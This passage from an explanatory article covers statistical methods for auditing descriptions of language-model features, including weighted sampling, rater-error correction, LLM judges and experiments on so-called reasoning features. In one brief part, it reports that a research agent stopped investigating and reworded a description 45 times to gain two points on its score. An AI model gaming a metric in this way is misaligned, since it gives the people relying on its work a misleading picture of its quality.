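According to the final paper, guided sampling reduced the number of images needed for a given accuracy about 13-fold, and Bayesian pooling reduced the number of ratings per image about 3-fold. Together they reduced the total number of ratings about 40-fold. The 30-fold reduction quoted earlier for sampling comes from the preprint.

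The gain from guided sampling depends on how well SigLIP, the lightweight model that guides it, recognises the neuron's concept. When SigLIP could barely recognise the concept, guided and uniform sampling had almost the same average error, about 27% of the true correlation. When it recognised the concept almost perfectly, guided sampling reduced the error from 68% to 9%.

The researchers then compared five explanation methods on 100 neurons from each of two image networks. They collected three ratings for each of 180 images per neuron, at a total cost of $2,160. Oikarinen and Weng's linear method, which fits the whole range of activations, produced the descriptions with the highest average correlation. Its advantage can't have come from longer descriptions, which the earlier comparison hadn't ruled out, because each method gave only one concept per neuron.

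The result is less secure than it looks, because the researchers used SigLIP both to help write the linear descriptions and to set the starting probabilities for the ratings. When they used the same starting probability for every image, the linear method still came first, but its lead over one other method was no longer statistically significant in either network. The best average correlation was only about 0.2.

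#### Adapting the design to rare features

The sampling rule could work badly for SAE features. When the legal-text feature activates, its activation is about 32 standard deviations above the mean, so active legal contexts account for nearly all of the sum. Even with a perfect guide, a sample of 180 would contain, on average, about 141 active legal contexts and fewer than two inactive legal contexts.

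About one sample in six would contain none of those inactive legal contexts. If the researcher also had to use such a sample to estimate how common legal text is, the estimated correlation would be about 0.95 instead of 0.28. To prevent this, the researcher can reserve a fixed number of labels for inactive contexts that seem to contain the concept.

### An audit of one feature

Suppose an auditor wants to check the explanation "fires on legal text" without knowing the true counts. The feature is active on 1,000 of the 1,000,000 contexts, and the auditor divides these into the 100 strongest activations and the other 900. A lightweight classifier then flags 12,000 of the inactive contexts as legal text, leaving 987,000 unflagged. The auditor reads 50 random contexts from each of these four strata.

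| Stratum | Contexts | Legal among the 50 read | Weight | Estimated legal contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly active | 100 | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Other active | 900 | 44 | 18 | 792 |
| Inactive, flagged | 12,000 | 37 | 240 | 8,880 |
| Inactive, not flagged | 987,000 | 0 | 19,740 | 0 |

The weighted estimate of precision is:

(100 + 792) / (100 + 792 + 8,880 + 0) = 892 / 9,772 = 0.091

Without weights, the same 200 labels would give a precision of 94/131, or 0.72. Weighting also changes recall from 0.94 to 0.89 and specificity from 0.63 to 0.991. The weighted precision, recall and specificity are all close to their true values of 0.09, 0.90 and 0.991.

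#### What zero in fifty means

The largest stratum contributed nothing to the estimate, but that doesn't mean it contains no legal text. The usual formula for a standard error is no help, because 50 identical answers have no spread and so appear to leave no uncertainty. Instead, the auditor can ask how common legal text could be if a sample of 50 still had a 5% chance of containing none:

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.058

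A rate of 5.8% would mean about 57,000 more legal contexts, and precision would fall to 892/67,000, or about 0.013. Reading more contexts from this stratum would narrow the range. The table applies if the auditor continues to find no legal text and the estimates for the other strata are correct.

| Contexts read in the last stratum | Highest plausible share of legal text | Lowest plausible precision |
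|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 0.013 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.070 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.083 |

Two hundred labels are enough to reject the description as too broad, because undiscovered legal text in the last stratum can only lower the precision, and sampling error in the other strata could raise it only to perhaps 0.11. A reliable estimate of the precision would take thousands of labels.

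Moving labels between strata would help only a little. If about 200 contexts in the last stratum were legal, the best way to divide 200 labels for estimating precision would be to use about 126 in that stratum. The chance that at least one of those 126 contexts was legal would still be only about 3%.

The auditor also has to be careful about using the classifier to choose which texts to review. *Counting Under Disagreement* considers a design that sends more texts to human reviewers where a model's confidence is low. This design underestimates the error on texts where the model is confident but wrong. In the audit, those would be the legal contexts that the classifier failed to flag.

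### Errors in the labels

The calculation so far assumes that the auditor recognises legal text perfectly. When a concept is rare, even moderate error rates can mean that most of the inputs flagged as containing it don't. Suppose a concept appears in 1% of inputs and raters are wrong 13% of the time, whether or not it is present. Out of 10,000 inputs, they correctly flag 87 of the 100 that contain the concept and wrongly flag 1,287 of the 9,900 that don't. Only 87 of the 1,374 flagged inputs, or about 6%, contain it. At the 23% error rate of the Mechanical Turk raters, the share would be about 3%. The same formula gave the precision of a description from its base rate earlier, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* applies it to medical tests.

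#### The Rogan–Gladen correction

When the error rates are known, a simple formula recovers the true frequency of the concept. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how it works. The observed frequency combines correct and false positives:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

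Solving for the true frequency gives:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity and specificity here measure the rater's accuracy, not the accuracy of the feature's description. In the example, both are 0.87 and the observed frequency is 0.1374, so the corrected frequency is 0.0074/0.74, or 1%.

Edwards and colleagues applied the formula to HIV tests of pregnant women in East Africa. Twelve of 225 rapid tests (5.3%) were positive. A separate study had compared the same kind of test with a more reliable one and found a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty came from the specificity, which was based on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

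The correction also works with sampling weights. Nineteen women had refused the test, so Edwards and colleagues weighted the others to resemble the whole group. This gave an estimate of 5.4%, which they then corrected to 2.5%.

#### When a language model does the labelling

Auditors may want a language model to label contexts because it can read far more of them than a person can. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to language models that grade other models' answers, and estimates the grader's error rates from a *calibration set* of answers with known labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected estimate becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity sum to just over 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

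Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99 produced the labels in the audit. The correction would raise the share of legal text in the flagged stratum only slightly, from 74% to 78%. In the last stratum, where the model found none, the formula would give an impossible share of −1.1%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a real case of this problem. An automated judge found no faults in a batch of conversations with AI agents, although human reviewers confirmed 23. Because the judge had flagged nothing, the corrected estimate could not rise above zero.

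Having the model label all 987,000 contexts in the last stratum would create the opposite problem. With a specificity of 0.99, it would wrongly flag nearly 9,900 of them, about as many as there are legal contexts in the whole corpus. The auditor could subtract the expected number of false positives, but if the estimated specificity were off by half a percentage point, the corrected count would change by about 5,000 contexts.

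A safer approach is to have a person check what the model flags. If the model read 3,000 contexts from the last stratum, it would wrongly flag about 30, which a person could read in a few minutes. This would remove most of the false positives, but it wouldn't find the legal contexts that the model missed.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes a method that doesn't need separate error rates. It starts from the human labels and adjusts them according to how the model's labels differ between the calibration set and the full set:

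estimate = human average + λ × (model average on the full set − model average on the calibration set)

The researcher chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose the auditor reads 50 of the 12,000 flagged contexts and labels 74% of them as legal, while the model labels 66% of those 50 and 70% of all 12,000 as legal. With λ at 1, the estimate is 0.74 + (0.70 − 0.66), or 78%. The human labels prevent the model's consistent errors from biasing the estimate, and the model's labels show that the 50 contexts contained slightly less legal text than the full set.

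Error rates can also differ between strata. Edwards and colleagues note that the correction is valid only if the sensitivity and specificity apply to the people in the main study. Inactive contexts that a classifier has flagged probably include insurance letters and political news, which are easier to mistake for legal text than recipes are. Error rates measured on random text would be too low for that stratum, so the auditor should estimate its error rates separately.

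### Putting bounds on what remains unknown

When the selection chances or error rates are unknown, researchers can use *quantitative bias analysis*, in which they assume a range of plausible values and recalculate the result for each. The range of precision for the last stratum of the audit was a simple example.

Gustafson and McCandless illustrate the approach with a case-control study from the late 1970s that linked coffee to pancreatic cancer. The study compared 367 patients with 643 controls and found an odds ratio of 2.75, with a 95% interval from 1.66 to 4.55. The controls were other hospital patients of the same doctors, and some may have cut down on coffee because they were ill. Gustafson and McCandless recalculated the odds ratio under several assumptions.

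| Possible problem | Assumption | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Coffee drinkers were somewhat less likely to enter the study | 2.12 (interval 1.28 to 3.66) |
| An unmeasured confounder | Eight combinations of its frequency and its links to coffee and cancer | 2.16 to 3.34 |
| Misreported coffee drinking | Sensitivity and specificity both around 0.9 | Interval 1.99 to 75.1 |

None of these problems alone was enough to remove the association, yet later research largely refuted it. Gustafson and McCandless suggest that several biases may have acted together, or that the association arose by chance because researchers had tested many associations. An explainer also considers many possible concepts, so a description can pass each of these checks and still be wrong.

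For features, a researcher can often calculate the lowest and highest possible recall and precision without making any assumptions. Suppose a published description of the legal-text feature is based on its top 100 examples, all of them legal, and nobody has read the other 900 active contexts. If none of the 900 are legal, recall is 0.1, and if all of them are, it is 1. This range is too wide to be useful. Precision has a narrower range, because the frequency of legal text in the corpus limits it to at most 0.1, and the 100 legal examples mean it is at least 0.01.

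### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting can correct a description's score, but it can't improve the description. In the football-and-chess example, a weighted audit would show that "chess" has low recall but would not suggest "football".

Labeling more examples later doesn't always correct a biased starting sample. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, trained classifiers to find kinds of document that made up about 1% of a collection. They left known subgroups out of the starting examples, then compared ways of choosing further examples to label. On news articles, almost every method recovered the missing subgroup. On hate speech, methods that chose the examples the classifier was least sure about recovered less of the missing subgroups than random sampling did, while one other method recovered 55%. These differences didn't show up in the overall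 scores.

An auditor's lightweight classifier could have the same weakness. If its training examples were all contracts, it might fail to flag court judgments. These would remain in the unflagged stratum, and a random sample of 50 contexts from that stratum would probably include none of them.

Weighting also can't recover inputs that had no chance of selection, though geneticists who sample only people with extreme values of a trait can partly get around this. *Comparison of mixed model based approaches for correcting for population substructure* (Onifade, Roy-Gagnon and colleagues, 2022) reports that an ordinary linear model gives biased estimates if geneticists analyse the measured trait values without allowing for how they chose people, but that other linear methods account for the sampling. These methods assume that the same straight-line relationship holds for the people who weren't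 sampled, and that assumption would be wrong for the snow-and-dogs neuron.

Finally, a researcher who forms a hypothesis from one sample needs another sample to test it. Suppose the auditor notices that the six active contexts without legal text are news reports that cite a statute, and changes the description to "citation of a statute". The new description will fit those six contexts because they suggested it. Delisle and Tan avoided this problem by writing descriptions from one set of Wikipedia articles and testing them on another, each of about 500,000 tokens. They used a third set to choose which features to study.

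The auditor can keep the weights and the method but needs new contexts, and probably a new classifier that searches for citations. Only 50 of the 100 strongly active contexts remain unread, so a larger test would require running the network on more text.

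## Testing explanations on inputs written for the purpose

An auditor who has run out of suitable text can write some. In the legal-text audit, the auditor came to suspect that the feature responds to citations of statutes. To test this, the auditor could take a contract that cites no statute, insert a citation, and run the network on both versions, then do the same with a news report. The results might look like this:

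| | Original text | Citation inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Inactive | Active |
| News report | Inactive | Active |

These results would show that the citation triggers the feature and that legal language alone does not. Natural text gives weaker evidence because citations and legal language usually occur together. In an experiment, the auditor can separate them by choosing which texts contain a citation.

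Nobody can observe the same man both as a smoker and as a non-smoker, but each text can serve as its own control. If *f*(*x*) is the activation on the original text and *f*(*x*′) is the activation on the edited version, the effect of the edit is:

effect = *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)

Topic, author and source can't explain the difference, because both versions share them. But an edit rarely changes only one thing. Inserting a citation also adds numerals and capital letters, so the auditor should try inserting something else that contains both, such as a street address.

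### The search for reasoning features

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer a question. To find the features involved in this reasoning, researchers often look for those that are more active on reasoning text than on other text. But reasoning text also contains more words such as "wait" and "therefore", so a feature that responded only to those words would pass the same test.

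Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used experiments to separate the two possibilities. They took reasoning text from two collections, one of difficult mathematics problems with worked solutions and one of general questions, and compared each with the Pile. From each collection they drew 1,000 texts, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded every feature's highest activation in each. They then ranked the features by *Cohen's d*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

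*d* = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation combines the spread within the two groups. In most configurations, Ma and colleagues kept the 100 features with the highest *d* as candidates. In the main experiments, the candidates' average *d* ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. With 1,000 texts in each group, chance would rarely shift *d* by more than about 0.1, so the differences are real, but they are not especially large. In one configuration with an average *d* of 0.83, a reasoning text had a higher activation than an ordinary one about two-thirds of the time.

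The study covers 22 configurations. The 14 main ones pair each of the two reasoning collections with each of seven layers from three models. Six more use other models, and the last two use different rules for ranking features.

#### Inserting a few tokens

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens with the highest average activation in the reasoning text. They inserted a few of these into 500 ordinary passages and measured how much the feature's activation rose, again using Cohen's *d*. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage, or inserting common two-word and three-word sequences. They classified the feature based on the method with the largest effect.

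The table combines their results by model and leaves out the two configurations with different ranking rules. Percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model containing the features | Candidates | Large effect (*d* of 0.8 or more) | Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | Small (0.2 to 0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (two sizes) | 1,200 | 45% | 12% | 18% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 200 | 36% | 13% | 20% | 32% |
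| Llama 3.1 8B | 200 | 32% | 18% | 26% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 (two sizes) | 378 | 4% | 10% | 34% | 53% |

Ma and colleagues' headline result is that 45% to 90% of the candidates activated after the researchers inserted a few tokens, depending on which of the 14 main configurations they used. Across all 22 configurations, the range is 43% to 96%. Both ranges include small effects. If activations were normally distributed, a *d* of 0.2 would mean that an edited passage had a higher activation than an unedited one only 56% of the time, which is a much weaker effect than switching the feature on.

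Choosing the best of eight methods doesn't explain the results, because with 500 passages in each group, chance alone would produce a *d* of 0.2 with at least one of the eight less than 1% of the time. The inserted tokens therefore had real effects on most candidates. Large effects were rare in Gemma 2 but occurred in nearly half of the candidates in Gemma 3.

Ma and colleagues also compared the size of the activations in one Gemma 3 configuration. The mean was 417 on ordinary text, 550 on ordinary text with a few tokens inserted, and 558 on reasoning text. The corresponding medians were 26, 69 and 144, so a few very large values probably account for much of the similarity between the last two means.

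#### Writing counterexamples

Some candidates barely responded to inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of these from each configuration with the help of a language model, Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini read the feature's top tokens and some strongly activating reasoning text, proposed what the feature detects, and then tried to prove that it does not detect reasoning. It wrote two kinds of text:

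- *False positives* contain the proposed pattern but no reasoning. Ma and colleagues counted one as successful if its activation was more than half the highest value on reasoning text.
- *False negatives* are paraphrases of activating passages that are meant to keep the reasoning but change the wording. These counted if the activation fell below 5% of the highest value.

Gemini wrote five inputs of each kind per round and stopped once three of each kind had succeeded or after ten rounds. It then gave a verdict on the feature.

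One feature activated on a passage about multiplying 63 by 400 in stages. Gemini's proposed explanation was that the feature detects words such as "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step descriptions. The feature also activated strongly on "To pack the fragile china securely, I need to wrap the plates separately".

None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations met the criteria for a reasoning feature, and neither did any of the 126 tested in the other eight configurations. Gemini gave high-confidence verdicts for 236 of the 248 features. Most of these features seemed to respond to ways of introducing or organising an explanation, such as "I need to figure out" or "We are given".

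#### Were the criteria too strict?

Ma and colleagues required a reasoning feature to be much more active on reasoning than on other text, to stay inactive on typical reasoning phrases where there is no reasoning, and to stay active when someone rewords the reasoning. A useful but imperfect feature could fail this test. If only one in ten of Gemini's attempts to find an error succeeded, it would still have a 79% chance of finding three false positives and three false negatives over ten rounds.

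Most of the features failed much faster than that. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 of them. For 31%, Gemini reached its target in the first round, meaning at least three of five attempts of each kind succeeded. Another 44% took two rounds. Strict criteria can't explain failures this frequent. However, the texts were written to cause failures, so they don't show how often the features would fail on ordinary text.

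We can be less sure that Gemini's texts were fair examples. In one activating passage, the writer reasons that subtraction is needed because Jane has seven stickers and gives away four. Gemini's paraphrase kept the reasoning but made the language impersonal, and the feature did not activate. But in its paraphrase for the multiplication feature, Gemini only remarked that patterns such as powers of ten make large multiplications simpler. A feature that tracked the calculation itself might reasonably be inactive there. Some false positives are also debatable, because planning how to pack china in a sensible order involves a little reasoning.

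A *positive control* would help settle this. In medicine, that means running a test on samples known to contain the disease, to check that the test detects it. Ma and colleagues could have run their procedure on features whose meaning was already clear, to see how many it wrongly rejected. They report no such check, so the result of zero out of 248 could be partly due to a test that few features of any kind would pass.

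#### Did the inserted tokens create unnatural text?

In the configuration where Ma and colleagues compared the methods, placing tokens at the start of a passage had the largest effect for 70% of features. Methods that kept a token's usual preceding words were seldom the best. Ma and colleagues conclude that the tokens are usually enough on their own. But the same result could arise if features respond unusually to a disrupted opening, such as three unrelated words, which people rarely write.

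Inserting three unrelated tokens in the same places would distinguish these explanations, but Ma and colleagues don't report doing so. The counterexamples avoid the problem because they were fluent text, but they covered only features that had not responded to inserted tokens. For most of the candidates, the only evidence against their being reasoning features comes from the unnatural passages.

The two experiments still undermine the original method of finding reasoning features. They give no reason to think that reasoning, rather than wording, caused the higher activations. Ma and colleagues don't claim that the models lack internal representations of reasoning. They note that reasoning could be spread over many features, or one feature could respond to both a phrase and some aspect of reasoning.

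#### Why an SAE might favour recurring words

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this result. They describe the model's internal state during reasoning as:

*h* = *a**v*₁ + *b**g*

Here *v*₁ is a direction that represents a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and *g* is everything that varies between different ways of expressing the reasoning. They assume that *g* is spread evenly over many other directions. SAE training commonly adds a penalty, λ, for using features. In their simplified version, the penalty sets values smaller than λ/2 along each direction to zero and reduces the rest by λ/2.

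Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1, λ is 0.4, and *g* is spread over 100 directions. The SAE's penalty would reduce the cue's value from 1 to 0.8, which preserves 64% of its squared size. The value along each of the other directions is typically only about 0.1, so the penalty would remove most of these values and preserve only about 1% of their total squared size.

This depends heavily on assuming that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If it had one, the SAE could keep it as easily as it keeps the cue. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments, not as proof of how trained SAEs behave.

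### Measuring sensitivity without a description

If a description fails on text written to test it, the cause could be either the description or the feature. A feature that seems to represent watermelons might activate on only some mentions of them, however well someone describes it. The sensitivity test by Tian and colleagues uses no description, so a bad description can't cause a low score.

One study gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activated a feature, asked it for ten similar ones, and recorded the share of the new passages that activated the feature. The features came from a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. From a random sample of 10,000, the study kept the 2,061 that activated often enough and still activated on shortened passages.

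Most features scored well, but some with good descriptions had low sensitivity. Of 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Ten passages give only a rough estimate for one feature, but chance alone doesn't explain this many low scores. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.86, about the average for SAEs of this size, only around ten of the 1,347 should have scored 0.5 or less. That calculation assumes the ten passages were independent, but they weren't quite independent. Two generated passages shared a run of at least two tokens 28% of the time, compared with 18% for two natural ones.

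The failures could also have come from poor imitations. To check, annotators rated new passages without knowing where they came from. Of 62 generated passages that had failed to activate a feature, they judged 79% to be indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83% of 24 passages that did activate it. The samples are too small to rule out a gap of 20 percentage points, but only one of the 62 seemed unrelated to the examples.

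Sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in those with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. One possible cause is *feature absorption*, in which a general feature stops activating where a more specific one does. A feature for mathematics might be inactive on algebra because algebra has its own feature. The comparison is imperfect because the filters removed 51% of features from the smaller SAEs and 79% from the largest, but the decline remained after Tian and colleagues accounted for how often features activate.

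The method depends on which examples the language model imitates. Given only the top examples of the football-and-chess feature, the model would write about chess, and the feature would get a perfect score. Tian and colleagues would probably avoid this because they draw five of their 15 examples with probability proportional to activation. Football accounts for 95% of that feature's total activation, so nearly all five would be about football.

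### Finding out why a description fails

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses both text written for the purpose and natural text to diagnose bad descriptions. It has four measures, each of which points to a different fault.

| Measure | Procedure | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Compare activations on text written from the description with those on random natural text | The description is wrong, or too imprecise for writing text that activates the feature |
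| Responsiveness | Compare activations on natural passages that clearly contain the concept with those on passages that lack it | Passages with the concept don't activate the feature more strongly |
| Purity | Check how consistently the strongest activations fall on passages with the concept | The feature also responds to other things |
| Faithfulness | Change the feature's activation and see how often the model then writes about the concept | The feature has little influence on whether the model mentions the concept |

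One SAE feature activates on the idiom "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the passages with the strongest activations did mention a belt. Ordinary belts are rare in random text, so the natural sample contained little evidence against the description. Only the clarity score revealed the error. It was low because a language model asked to write about belts produced text that didn't activate the feature.

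Different patterns of scores indicate different faults. One description captured its feature's main meaning, but low purity showed that the feature had other meanings too. Another description was too broad, which lowered both responsiveness and purity.

Puri and colleagues use language models to write text that contains a concept, but not to write text that lacks it. A model told to avoid a subject may produce unusual text, because mentioning the subject can steer the model toward it. Random natural passages avoid this problem.

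FADE also gave lower scores for larger SAEs. When the number of features rose from 16,000 to 65,000, average clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46, while purity fell only from 0.69 to 0.66. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes them harder to describe precisely. Tian and colleagues' results suggest that some features are also less reliable, which would lower clarity even with a perfect description.

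### Revising a description through experiments

A language model can also use the results of its tests to improve a description. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built a system that does this in five steps:

1. GPT-5 reads a feature's ten top examples and proposes four explanations.
2. It writes a text that should activate the feature if a given explanation is right.
3. The system runs the text through the network and records the activation.
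4. GPT-5 accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or keeps it and tries another text.
5. Once testing ends, it combines the accepted explanations into one description.

Neuronpedia described one feature as detecting English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the description to "can't".

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on ten features from each of 12 layers, four in each of three models. *Generative accuracy* is how often a sentence written from a feature's description strongly activates that feature. It averaged 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia across the 12 layers. Predictive accuracy, a simulation score on natural text, differed less, at 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia.

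The larger gain is not very surprising, because SAGE keeps explanations that lead GPT-5 to write activating text, which is nearly what generative accuracy measures. Generative accuracy also favours descriptions of the strongest activations, because a sentence counts only if its activation reaches half the maximum among the top examples. For the football-and-chess feature, that threshold would be about 5. Sentences about chess would pass with activations of about 10, while sentences about football would fail with activations of about 2, so the incomplete description "chess" would score better than the correct "football or chess".

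#### An audit of 50 descriptions

Parkhamchuk and Payne examined Delphi's descriptions of 50 features from an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B and judged that 19 had failed.

| Problem | Descriptions |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Missed that the feature mainly affects the model's output | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

With only 50 features, a failure rate of 38% is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 52%. The failure rate also depends on Parkhamchuk and Payne's criteria, which include readability. They say that Tian and colleagues found poor sensitivity in most interpretable features, but the figure in that study was 6%, using a cut-off of 0.5.

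They then built an agent that could test its own hypotheses by writing positive, negative and contrasting examples. It corrected some clear mistakes. For example, Delphi had described one feature as responding to the word "on", when it responds to nouns related to television. The two often appear together, so the top examples alone could easily suggest the wrong explanation.

Across 27 features, however, the agent averaged a lower score than Delphi on three standard tests (81.6% versus 83.8%). This may be partly because the agent was trying to raise its score. In one case, it stopped investigating and reworded a description 45 times to gain two percentage points.

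Human experts with access to similar tools averaged only 67.6%. For one feature, the explanation "the phrase *so far*" scored 97.5% on detection, while an expert's fuller description, which included "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the scorer applies detailed descriptions poorly. If so, standard scores may not rise when experiments lead to better explanations.

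### What written inputs leave out

Texts that a language model writes for a test are not a sample of the corpus, because the model has its own habits of phrasing and tends to choose typical examples. If asked for ten pieces of legal text, it might cite a statute in eight of them. The example feature would activate on those eight, and the explanation "fires on legal text" would appear to have a precision of 0.8, although its precision in the corpus is 0.09.

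Sampling weights can't correct this figure directly, because nobody knows the chance that the model would write a given text or how common similar texts are in the corpus. But the auditor can use the experiment and the corpus for different parts of the calculation:

precision = Σ (share of natural concept text that is of type *t*) × (share of written texts of type *t* that activate the feature)

If the feature activates on every legal text written for the test that cites a statute and on none of the others, the auditor still needs to know what share of natural legal text cites a statute to estimate precision. If 9% of a random sample of legal passages from the corpus do, precision is 0.09 × 1 + 0.91 × 0 = 0.09. This estimate is valid only if the feature activates similarly on test and natural texts of the same type, which the auditor can check on a few natural passages of each type.

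The calculation also requires the auditor to think of the right types of input. An auditor who tested the "bank" feature only on English sentences about loans and rivers would not learn that it fails to activate on German text. Language models can also overlook the role of language. Puri and colleagues warn that a model may describe a feature for a concept in English as representing the concept itself, but mention the language when the text is in any other language.

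Agents such as SAGE reduce the problem by proposing several explanations, but their first ideas all come from the top examples. Showing the agent weaker activations, near misses and random passages before it starts would give it more ideas to test. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that this variety kept their agent from focusing too much on patterns that appear only at the highest activations.

### What triggers a feature and what the feature does

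All of these experiments except FADE's faithfulness test change the input and measure the feature's activation. They can show what makes a feature activate, but not how the feature affects the model's output, and the two may be quite different.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates on sentences about business and competition. Raising its activation made the model more likely to write about war, which suggests that the feature is related to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who read only the activating passages would have missed the connection to war.

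They tested separately whether a description captured what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. For the first test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For the second, they amplified the feature while the model containing it generated text, then did the same with two randomly chosen features. A judge had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

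For one group of SAE features in Gemma 2, descriptions based mainly on top examples passed the output test 49% of the time. Descriptions based on the words a feature makes more likely passed 56% of the time, but usually did worse at identifying what triggers the feature. Descriptions based on both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

This distinction matters for the seven features in Parkhamchuk and Payne's audit that seemed mainly to affect the model's output. One appears to predict that the next word will relate to applications. A description of the preceding text scored 85.5% on detection, while an expert's description of the prediction scored 55%, because detection tests only what triggers a feature.

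Changing a feature's activation can also create unnatural conditions, as unnatural text does. For each of three candidate reasoning features, Ma and colleagues added twice the feature's maximum activation while a model answered difficult questions. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the number of correct answers fell from eight to six with one feature and to three with another, and stayed at eight with the third. On a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%, depending on the feature. Ma and colleagues describe the changes as minimal or harmful, but the largest fall, 24 percentage points, is not minimal. That fall also doesn't show that the feature takes part in reasoning, because an activation that far outside the normal range could disrupt almost anything the model does. A better test would remove the feature only where it is normally active and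 compare the damage with the damage from removing an unrelated feature of similar strength.
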